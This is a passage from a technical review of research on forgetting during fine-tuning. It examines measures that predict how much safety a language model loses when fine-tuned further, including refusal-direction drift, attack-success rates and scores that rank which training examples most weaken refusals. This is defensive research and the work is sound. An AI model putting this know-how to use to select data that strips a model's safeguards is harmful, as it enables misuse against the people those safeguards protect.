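The proof assumes a class of models that neural networks don't in general belong to, as the paper acknowledges. It also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor in the experiments was forward KL. The two can differ greatly, since forward KL is infinite if the new model gives zero probability to any answer the original sometimes gave.

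### KL divergence in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using RL and SFT at many settings. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and a coding test. As the model learned the new task, benchmark scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. Scores also fell as models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters learned the chemistry task through SFT.

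In language models, forward KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the toy network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They give scores for the other predictors only on the toy task, so their language-model results don't show that KL predicts forgetting better than weight or activation measures do.

RL changed the model's representations less than SFT did. The researchers compared RL and SFT models of similar accuracy with the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original was 0.94 for the RL models and 0.56 for the SFT models. Ordinary CKA responds little to changes in low-variance directions, so a variant based on neighbours may be more useful here. But a difference between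 two methods doesn't show that the score would rank models trained with the same method by capability loss.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship on other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They compared RL with SFT on answers from a larger model and with Self-SFT, which uses correct answers the model itself wrote before training. RL again caused the least forgetting.

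The table covers the two smallest models. The first number in each cell is forward KL on the new task, estimated from 100 examples, and the second is the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
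| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

In every row, RL has the lowest KL and the smallest drop. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL has the smaller drop in four of the six rows. Chen and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For the twelve SFT models in the table, the correlation is 0.37, which could easily be due to chance. KL's predictive power therefore comes mostly from separating RL from SFT, and a developer already knows which method they used.

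KL values also can't be compared across tasks. RL on arithmetic gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 and no drop, while Self-SFT on knowledge questions gave the Qwen model a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. Answer length may explain some of this, because KL adds up over the words of an answer.

These drops also reflect more than lost capability. Chen and colleagues' average includes two safety tests, so a model that became easier to misuse would show a larger drop.

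Both papers conclude that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's current answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing an explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instructions. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

### When RL forgets, and which prompts to use

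Later work found that RL can make models that process both images and text forget a lot. In *CFA* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's largest drop on any benchmark was only 1% to 2% after RL on a navigation task, but 25% to 39% after RL on medical questions or puzzles. Both a smaller and a larger model lost much more than the 4-billion-weight one after RL on the navigation task, so neither the training method nor the model's size was enough to predict forgetting.

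*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also found severe forgetting after RL, but it argues against measuring KL on the current task, because only KL on the earlier tasks limits how far performance on them can fall. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL between the old and new models on a set of prompts is K, accuracy on those prompts can change by at most √(K/2). A KL of 0.02 on an earlier task therefore means that accuracy on it can drop by at most ten percentage points. KL on the new task gives no such limit, because the model's answers to other prompts can change by any amount.

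*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise measures KL on the tasks the model should retain. Shenfeld and colleagues prefer to measure it on the new task because nobody can list everything a language model could do before training. That is a fair reason, but a developer worried about a particular ability doesn't need a full list and can measure KL on prompts for that ability.

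One of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments connects KL with the first-order term g·d. At each step of training a toy network, they computed the cosine between the update and the gradient of the loss on clothing images, the old task. Steps that caused a larger KL change on the digits, the new task, tended to point more in the direction that raised the clothing loss. In that network, new-task KL was therefore partly a proxy for the update's direction relative to the old task.

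### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, proposed a predictor that needs only the weights: the number of intruder dimensions, which LoRA often creates. To find these strong new directions in a weight matrix, they:

1. compute the SVD of the matrix before and after fine-tuning
2. take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix
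3. compute the cosine of each with every output direction of the original matrix
4. count a direction as an intruder if its largest cosine is below a threshold, such as 0.5

Suppose ten directions of the original matrix have strengths between 8 and 10, and many others have a strength of about 1. If fine-tuning adds a strength of 12 along an even mixture of 100 of the weak directions, that mixture becomes the strongest direction. Its cosine with each weak direction is only about 0.1, so it counts as an intruder. If fine-tuning adds only 0.4, the mixture reaches a strength of about 1.4 and ranks below the ten strong directions, so the test doesn't cover it.

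This test compares single vectors, so it can count a rotation of the original directions as a new direction. An even mixture of the five strongest original directions has a cosine similarity of 0.447 with each, so it would count as an intruder even though it lies entirely in their span. Such mixing is probably rare among the top ten directions, because full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders there.

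Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders in RoBERTa, an early language model, after training it to classify text, and in LLaMA2-7B after training it on code or mathematics. For RoBERTa, they varied the learning rate and length of LoRA training on one task. The number of intruders had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 with the rise in loss on text similar to its pre-training data. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

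The figure of 0.971 comes from one task and one LoRA rank. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, but they normally produce larger updates too, so the number of intruders may partly reflect the size of the update.

To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

new matrix = fine-tuned matrix + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ

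Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, setting λ to 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

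As a control, weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. But weakening an original direction removes something the model learned in pre-training, whereas weakening an intruder mostly undoes fine-tuning, so the control was almost certain to do worse. A fairer control would undo a part of the fine-tuning update that is equally large but contains no intruder. The experiment does show that the model could keep the new skill even when each intruder was much weaker.

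The number of intruder dimensions can't be used to compare forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, yet it caused more forgetting than LoRA when the model learned one task. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, LoRA added intruder dimensions with every task and lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks.

Intruder dimensions also suggest that an update at right angles to the original weights isn't always safe. Mou and colleagues treated a low cosine with the original model's main directions as a sign that safety training would do little damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if the new direction is strong enough to reach the top of the spectrum. The two views are compatible, because an unfamiliar direction may be harmful only when it is strong, and a score based only on angles doesn't measure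 strength.

### How strong must an update be?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for the strength at which an intruder should appear. It uses the singular values σᵢ of the original matrix and assumes that the update's directions are random relative to the matrix's own:

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

threshold = 1 / √D(z₀)

Here p is the number of singular values, c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and z₀ is a value slightly above the largest singular value. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the threshold is half the largest singular value. A new direction can therefore stand out even when it is weaker than the strongest original ones, because it combines with the existing directions.

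Dividing the threshold by the strength of the update's leading direction shows how far one could scale the update before an intruder appears. A result of 1.5 means an intruder would appear if the update were 50% stronger, while a result below 1 predicts that the trained model already has one.

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 LoRA updates for seven models. It predicted the threshold within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Using each update's median measured threshold for all its matrices did about as well (83%), though that requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for predicting which matrices would have intruders at the strength used in training. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. Intruders appeared somewhat early, typically at about 67% to 83% of the predicted strength.

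Results varied widely between models. After rank-256 LoRA training on mathematics, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, and the model lost 9.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. OLMo-2-7B had no intruders and lost no points on HellaSwag.

To connect the threshold with forgetting, Xie and Alanwar multiplied each update by a range of factors and recorded the factor at which perplexity on Wikipedia text passed 1.5 times its original value. Across 16 updates, this factor had a correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold. Differences in update size alone would produce some of this correlation, because doubling an update halves the factor needed both to create intruders and to raise perplexity that far.

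In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar strengthened only the layers above the threshold or only those below it, keeping the total size of the added update the same. Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. In the Qwen and Llama models, strengthening the layers above did only about 1.5 times as much damage as strengthening those below. The location of an update evidently matters, but how much varies greatly between models.

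The threshold was less useful for choosing which layers to restrain. When Xie and Alanwar limited each layer's update according to its own threshold, the rise in Mistral's perplexity shrank from 4.71 to 1.77. Shrinking every layer's update equally, by the same average amount, did about as well. Halving the learning rate did better, with a rise of 1.12. The formula can indicate that a model is fragile, but the overall size of the update seems to explain most of the forgetting that a developer could prevent.

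Xie and Alanwar also explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In their experiments, it spread each update over more than 300 directions, and the strongest part that differed from the original matrix's leading directions reached less than 1% of the threshold. Full fine-tuning can still cause forgetting, so staying below the threshold does not rule it out.

### Rotation of singular vectors

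Other results concern how far training rotates the original singular vectors. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. To test out-of-distribution (OOD) ability, meaning performance in conditions unlike those in training, they changed these values to 11, 12 and 13.

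OOD accuracy rose early in SFT and then fell, although accuracy under the training rules kept improving. RL afterwards recovered much of the loss. In an earlier paper, Jin and colleagues give the figures for both models:

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The test had 234 puzzles, so the Qwen model's loss and recovery each amount to about six puzzles and could be due to chance. The loss is also measured against the best SFT checkpoint rather than the original model, so it differs from forgetting as other studies measure it.

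To find out what had changed in the weights, Jin and colleagues combined the singular values from one checkpoint with the singular vectors from another. Restoring the earlier singular values made almost no difference to accuracy, but restoring the earlier singular vectors changed it substantially in LLaMA. LLaMA's OOD ability recovered when they restored the vectors in the first ten and last five layers, or the strongest 768 and weakest 1,024 directions. Qwen's OOD ability changed much less.

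The paper concludes that rotation of the singular vectors contributes more to capability loss than changes in the singular values. But training changed the singular values by at most about 0.005, so restoring the old vectors gives almost the original matrix and undoes nearly all of the training, whereas restoring the old values undoes almost none of it. The result would therefore look much the same whichever feature of the update had caused the loss.

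In the earlier paper's reverse experiment, putting the singular vectors from the end of SFT into the RL-trained model cut OOD accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6% in LLaMA and from 19.8% to 19.0% in Qwen. The same objection applies, and Qwen's drop amounts to about two puzzles.

The amount of rotation didn't distinguish loss from recovery either. In the earlier paper, SFT damaged OOD ability and RL restored it, yet both produced almost the same curve of principal angles, rising from 25–30° for the leading directions to nearly 90° for the weakest. This is unsurprising, because principal angles have no sign. The later paper, however, found almost no rotation in the leading directions after SFT.

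Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks. SFT on written-out mathematical reasoning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six other tests from 55.3 to 51.1, and RL on mathematics then raised it to 54.6. RL without any SFT first did far more harm, a clear exception to the rule that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. After 400 steps, the model's score on GPQA had fallen from 33.9 to 15.2, and its score on a safety test from 74.5 to 6.5.

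### How much of this applies to value training?

None of the experiments behind this section's correlations and R² values trained a model to refuse harmful requests or adopt different values. *RL's Razor* trained language models on mathematics, science and tool use, and *Retaining by Doing* trained them on instruction following, knowledge questions and arithmetic. The work on intruder dimensions mainly used text classification, mathematics, code and general instructions, and the rotation studies used games, navigation and mathematics.

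The closest evidence on preference training comes from an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The answers came from sources other than the model being trained. At the same accuracy, SimPO changed the model's outputs about as much as SFT did and caused similar forgetting. This suggests that preference training on other models' answers could share SFT's problems. But the pairs were correct and incorrect answers to science questions, so the experiment tested the method and not the effect of teaching values.

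The link between new-task KL and forgetting could also be weaker for value training, because some value training is meant to change the answers completely. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.1, and safety training raises this to 0.99. Treating refusal and compliance as the only two outcomes, forward KL on that request is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) ≈ 3.82

KL divergence on a harmful prompt will be about the same for every model that learns to refuse it reliably, whether or not the model has also lost the ability to write code. KL on coding prompts, or on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, would be a better measure of side effects.

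Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and related a subspace measure to capability scores after safety training. But the two methods also differ in how many weights they train and how widely they spread the changes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap. A clearer test would compare many versions of one model, all safety-trained with the same method, and check whether the measure ranks them by how much capability they lost.

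## Which measures predict the loss of safety after further fine-tuning?

A predictor of safety loss is most useful if it works before fine-tuning, when developers can still change the data. Afterward, they can test the model's safety directly by sending it harmful requests. Some published predictors work before fine-tuning, while others need the fine-tuned model's weights or activations. Predictors may estimate the damage from a whole dataset, a single training example or one layer's update.

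### How an orthogonal update can curve towards safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues find this puzzling because pruning experiments suggest that refusals depend on a small part of a model, which an unrelated update should almost always miss. In a model with three billion weights and a sensitive subspace of 1,000 dimensions, a random update would have on average only one part in three million of its squared length in that subspace.

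To explain this, they measure safety by the log-probability the model gives to ideal answers. They start from the earlier approximation that a small update d to an ideally aligned model lowers safety by about ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix on the safety data. The sensitive subspace is the span of F's leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which a small change to the weights alters the safe answers most.

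Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of fine-tuning, H the curvature matrix of that loss, and t the training time. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the weights move by

d(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The term −tg moves the weights in a straight line. The term ½t²Hg bends the path, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g is at right angles to the sensitive subspace, Hg may not be.

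Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero, and the new task's loss is −a + 0.4ab. At the start, the loss slopes only along a, so training increases a and leaves b alone. Once a is positive, the loss also slopes along b, and training pushes b below zero. Early on, a is about t and b is about −0.2t², where t is the training time. If the safety loss is 10b², it grows as about 0.4t⁴. It is about 0.025 at t = 0.5 and 0.4 at t = 1, so doubling the training time makes the safety loss about sixteen times larger.

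Springer and colleagues call the general case the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of F's curvature lies in a few directions, and it is at least λ (lambda) in each of them.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient g has almost no component in those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the part of Hg in those directions, weighted by F, has a size of at least γ (gamma).

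Under these conditions, the Fisher-weighted movement into the sensitive subspace is at least ½γt², minus smaller terms. The loss of safety is half the square of that movement, so it is at least γ²t⁴/8, again minus smaller terms. In the example, γ² is 3.2, which gives the same 0.4t⁴ as before.

Fourth-power growth is slower at first than the quadratic growth from an overlapping update. Safety would therefore seem stable and then collapse suddenly, so a safety test early in training could miss the problem.

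Springer and colleagues show that they can relax the assumption of an ideal starting model, but the result depends on other assumptions too. The losses must be smooth, and training must follow the exact gradient, whereas real training takes finite, noisy steps. If the sensitive subspace rotates during training, the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh the rotation. The result also applies only early in training.

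The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. Fourth-power growth is still plausible in the ideal case, where moving along g has no first-order effect on the safe answers. The t² term is then zero, and the t³ term must be zero too, because otherwise the KL divergence would be negative on one side of the starting point. But other fourth-order terms could add to the γ term or partly cancel it.

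Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in a real model, because estimating the necessary curvature took too much computation, and they did not compare the growth of harmfulness over time with t⁴. Their claim that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" therefore applies to models that meet the three conditions, and they tested only the first directly. They found that F's eigenvalues fell off sharply, but some concentration was guaranteed because they estimated F from 100 safe answers. With one gradient per answer, a matrix of this kind has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

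### The Overlap Score

The experiments mainly test a simpler quantity. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients on the safe answers to 4,096 numbers with a random projection and used them to build F. After fine-tuning, they compressed the weight update in the same way to get a vector u, and calculated

Overlap Score = uᵀFu

This is the approximate loss of safety from the theory, apart from the factor of ½ and the compression. Two models were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and another model rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5.

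| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
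| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the openly harmful answers and the two kinds of bad advice than for the benign datasets. It was not clearly different from the benign scores for the selected Alpaca instructions, which earlier researchers had picked from an ordinary instruction dataset because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Yet these instructions made LLaMA about as harmful as the bad medical advice did. A warning would have been most useful for this dataset, because a person reading the openly harmful answers or the bad advice could see that they were bad.

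The score also distinguishes types of data better than it distinguishes degrees of harm. Full fine-tuning on mathematics problems made the Qwen model almost as harmful as full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did, yet the paper includes the mathematics problems among the benign datasets with low overlap. Springer and colleagues report no correlation coefficient between the score and harmfulness.

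For LoRA, they found no clear relationship. They suggest that intruder dimensions may make the original model's Fisher information less relevant, or that the score needs the curvature term they could not compute. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune open-weight models.

The formula uses the finished weight update, so it can predict the result of a safety test only after fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues describe the method as needing only the fine-tuning dataset and F. The score also quadruples when the update doubles in size, and the paper doesn't check whether size alone would separate the datasets equally well. It might, because in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network a Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting no better than the update's largest singular value did.

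### Movement along trait and refusal directions

Other predictors track changes in a model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, finds a direction for a trait such as malice, sycophancy or making up facts. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show the trait and when they don't. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight chat models on a range of datasets and measured how far the activations shifted along each direction. The paper reports a strong correlation between larger shifts and stronger expression of the trait.

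That measurement needs the fine-tuned model, but the paper also proposes one that does not. This second measurement projects the answers in the training data onto the trait direction, then subtracts the projection of the original model's own answers to the same prompts. A large difference suggests that the data will push the model towards the trait. Both measurements are signed, so they distinguish movement towards malice from movement away from it. They also cover traits other than refusal.

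Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, track refusal itself. Building on Wollschläger and colleagues' work, they represent it as a cone, meaning all the combinations of a few refusal directions with no negative weights. If B is a matrix with k orthonormal directions spanning the original model's cone, and h is the activation on a harmful prompt, their main measures are:

- **Alignment:** ‖Bᵀh‖ / ‖h‖, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the refusal subspace
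- **Projected magnitude:** ‖Bᵀh‖, the length of the activation's projection onto that subspace
- **Cone drift:** one minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the refusal subspaces before and after fine-tuning
- **Interference:** the length of the part of a training step's change to h that lies in the refusal subspace, divided by the length of the whole change

They recorded these measures at six points while fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did the same in a second run that penalised changes within the refusal subspace.

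| Training steps | Cone drift, standard | Attack success, standard | Cone drift, with penalty | Attack success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7% | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 11% | 0.03 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 17% | 0.05 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 23% | 0.07 | 10% |
| 700 | 0.25 | 31% | 0.09 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.11 | 12% |

In the standard run, alignment also fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Asif and Amiri give no correlation coefficient, but the table implies a correlation of 0.986 between cone drift and attack success. The number of training steps correlates slightly more strongly with attack success, at 0.995. Anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with attack success in a single run, so this run can't show that refusal geometry is a better predictor than the number of training steps.

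Cone drift reached 0.07 after 100 steps in the standard run and after 400 steps with the penalty, and attack success was similar at those points (11% and 10%). In this comparison, drift predicted attack success better than the number of steps did. However, the penalty may also have made the whole update smaller, and the paper doesn't compare drift with update size as a predictor.

The alignment measure can't be negative, so an activation pointing directly away from refusal scores as high as one pointing towards it. The starting value of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means the refusal subspace held 83% of the activation's squared length. The subspace may contain components common to all prompts, and measuring alignment on harmless prompts would show whether it does.

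### Scoring individual training examples

A developer who can identify the riskiest examples in a dataset could remove them before training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SQSD, a score for identifying these examples that is built from two reference directions in weight space. The danger direction is the weight update from SFT on 3,000 harmful examples, and the safety direction is the update from DPO on safety preferences.

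They first tracked three models during LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The projection of the weight change onto the danger direction rose steadily, while its projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. A reward model's safety score for Qwen3-8B fell only from about 5 to 4 as the danger projection rose to 6. The score then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed.

Part of this drift may come from the training method. The ordinary fine-tuning used SFT, and the danger direction also came from SFT, whereas the safety direction came from DPO. The first two updates might therefore resemble each other even if their data differed. Comparing the ordinary fine-tuning with a third direction, from SFT on other harmless data, would have tested this.

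To score an example z, Wang and colleagues calculate the update Δ(z) that one training step on it would cause, then add up over the weight matrices:

SQSD(z) = Σ [cos(Δ(z), danger direction) − cos(Δ(z), safety direction)]

The score keeps the sign of the update and discards its size, the reverse of the Overlap Score. Discarding size mattered because short answers otherwise tended to get high scores whether or not they did much damage.

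The researchers ranked the examples in two instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, by risk and formed five groups of 1,000 from each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, attack success was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, from the highest-risk group to the lowest. They ran 12 such tests, covering three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Attack success fell at every step in 10 of them. A random ordering of five groups would do so once in 120 tests on average.

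The paper also includes several alternative scores. The last column below shows the average gap in attack success between the highest- and lowest-risk groups, calculated from the paper's results.

| Score | What it uses | Tests with a fall at every step | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails danger data | Direction of the update | 5 of 6 | 55.3 |
| SQSD, Aegis danger data | Direction of the update | 5 of 6 | 44.5 |
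| Reward model | The text of the example | 1 of 6 | 43.8 |
| LARF | Similarity of representations to safe and unsafe examples | 0 of 6 | 33.8 |
| Bi-Anchor, gradients | Similarity of gradients to safe and harmful examples | 1 of 6 | 6.7 |
| Self-Inf-N | Size of the gradient and length of the answer | 0 of 6 | 6.5 |
| Bi-Anchor, representations | Similarity of representations to harmful examples | 0 of 6 | 0.6 |

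The size of an example's gradient therefore predicted its risk poorly. The reward model did much better, although it uses only the text. It identified the most and least risky groups about as well as SQSD with the Aegis data, but it ranked the groups in between poorly. A developer who only wants to remove the worst examples might gain little from SQSD, which is more complicated.

The figure of 10 out of 12 is probably too favourable. SQSD calculates the update for the danger direction from a checkpoint in a pilot fine-tuning run, chosen because safety was changing quickly there, rather than from the original model. When the most sensitive checkpoint gave scores that did not consistently predict the damage, Wang and colleagues sometimes chose a lower-ranked one. They list three such substitutions among the 12 tests, and all three produced a fall at every step. Without them, the count might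 have been seven. In most cases the pilot run used the same dataset that SQSD then scored, so the method can be applied before the final training run but still requires some training first.

Testing one model's scores on another gives better evidence. When examples were grouped by their risk scores on Qwen3-8B, the higher-risk groups also did more damage to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. From the highest-risk group to the lowest, attack success fell from 55% to 7% on the 14-billion model and from 29% to 2% on the 32-billion model. Scores also transferred in both directions between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. This suggests that some examples are risky for many models, and that developers could score data on a small model before training a large one.

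### Similarity between safety data and later data

Another approach requires no fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines whether safety training lasts longer when its data differ from the data used for later fine-tuning. The researchers trained base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples chosen for each later task. They chose the examples most similar to the task, the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity as the cosine between last-token representations from a model without safety training.

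They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets, two meant to weaken safety and two ordinary ones. The main results cover the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, and appendices add three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. For the Llama models without extra defences, the high-similarity version gave more unsafe answers than the low-similarity version in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average difference of 4.8 percentage points. The paper highlights a reduction of 10.33 points, though its results include one of 11.66.

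But much of the difference in the larger model existed before the later fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the 13-billion-weight model started at 16.7% unsafe answers in the high-similarity version and 10.3% in the low-similarity version, a gap of 6.3 points. After fine-tuning, the average gap was 5.5 points. In that setting, low similarity made the model safer to begin with but did not reduce how much safety it lost later. The smaller model's two versions started almost equal and ended 2 to 3 points apart on average. This is better evidence for the claim, but the effect is small.

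The amount of safety data had a larger influence. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, 53% of the 13-billion-weight model's answers were unsafe if its safety training had used all 7,700 examples, compared with 70% if it had used only the 5,000 least similar ones. Keeping all the safety data would therefore have worked better than selecting the least similar part.

The paper also covers similarity within the later dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 questions from one cluster of similar Alpaca questions raised the share of unsafe answers from zero to 56%. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful data raised it to only 41%. But all the questions in the cluster of similar questions asked for lists, so their format might explain the damage equally well.

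Data similarity is the easiest of these predictors to calculate in advance, but it requires the original safety data. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish this data, so it is mostly the developers who can use this method.

### A weight distance for choosing layers

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, predict which layers of a LoRA update are responsible for the loss of safety. They construct a projection P onto the directions of the alignment update, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. For each layer's LoRA update Δ, they calculate the distance

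d = ‖Δ − PΔ‖

This is the size of the part of the update that lies outside the alignment directions. Their measure, E-DIEM, then rescales the distance:

E-DIEM = (largest d − smallest d) / (interquartile range of d) × (d − average d)

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the values. The rescaling uses the same largest, smallest and average distances for every layer, so it doesn't change their order. Removing the ten layers with the highest E-DIEM is therefore the same as removing the ten with the largest distance d. Because d grows with the size of the update, update size is an obvious alternative measure.

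The problem with full-rank matrices described earlier also affects this projection. If the alignment update is a square matrix of full rank, P leaves every LoRA update unchanged, so all the distances are zero. The result therefore depends on how an implementation drops the weaker directions or approximates P.

Ao and colleagues tested E-DIEM by using it to select layers. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 25.3%. Removing the ten layers that E-DIEM selected lowered it to 6.9%. They also compared E-DIEM directly with SafeLoRA, an existing method that selects layers by cosine similarity and replaces them with their projections, by applying the same replacement to the layers E-DIEM selected. Attack success was 0.3 to 3.9 points lower with E-DIEM than with SafeLoRA in all four models they tested.

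The tables include no correlation between a layer's distance and how much that layer reduces safety, and no control that removes ten random layers or the ten with the largest updates. Removing anywhere from 5 to 20 layers left attack success between 6.9% and 8.6%, so the exact selection may not matter much.

### Unseen datasets and simple rivals

A convincing predictor would use a rule fixed in advance, work on datasets not used to design it, and outperform a simpler predictor.

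| Predictor | Models | When it is available | Test on new data or models | Rivals compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap Score | 2 | After fine-tuning | Seven datasets, but no cut-off fixed in advance | None |
| Refusal-cone drift | 1 | During fine-tuning | None | None |
| SQSD | 3, plus 2 larger ones for transfer | After a pilot run | Transfer between models | Reward model, gradient size, three similarity scores |
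| Data similarity | 5 | Before fine-tuning | Four later tasks, with the same selection rule | Random selection |
| E-DIEM | 4 | After fine-tuning | None for prediction | Cosine similarity, the original DIEM formula |

*Persona Vectors* also applied its data projection to ordinary chat datasets not built to produce a trait. SQSD was compared with the widest set of other measures, but its checkpoint selection means that Dolly and Alpaca were not truly unseen. Every later task was a fair test of the data-similarity rule, because the researchers chose the safety examples before fine-tuning and did not adjust the rule afterwards.

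None of the five predictors in the table has been tested against the total size of the weight update. The SQSD experiments come closest with a comparison to gradient size, but only for single examples. The omission matters most for the Overlap Score and E-DIEM, because both increase with the size of the update and already require the finished weights. Calculating the update's size from those weights would take almost no extra work, and comparing it with the two scores would show whether the update's direction improves the prediction.

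## Does removing the overlap prevent the damage?

A similarity measure can predict interference without identifying its cause, which an intervention tests more directly. If safety training weakens a capability by moving the weights along directions the capability depends on, blocking movement along those directions should preserve the capability, while blocking the same number of random directions should not. The comparison is fair only if both versions learn the intended task equally well and change the weights by similar amounts. Otherwise, the capability may have survived only because the safety training was weaker.

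### Keeping safety training out of capability directions

Sun and colleagues came close to this test with Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient on each of a few small sets of capability examples. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
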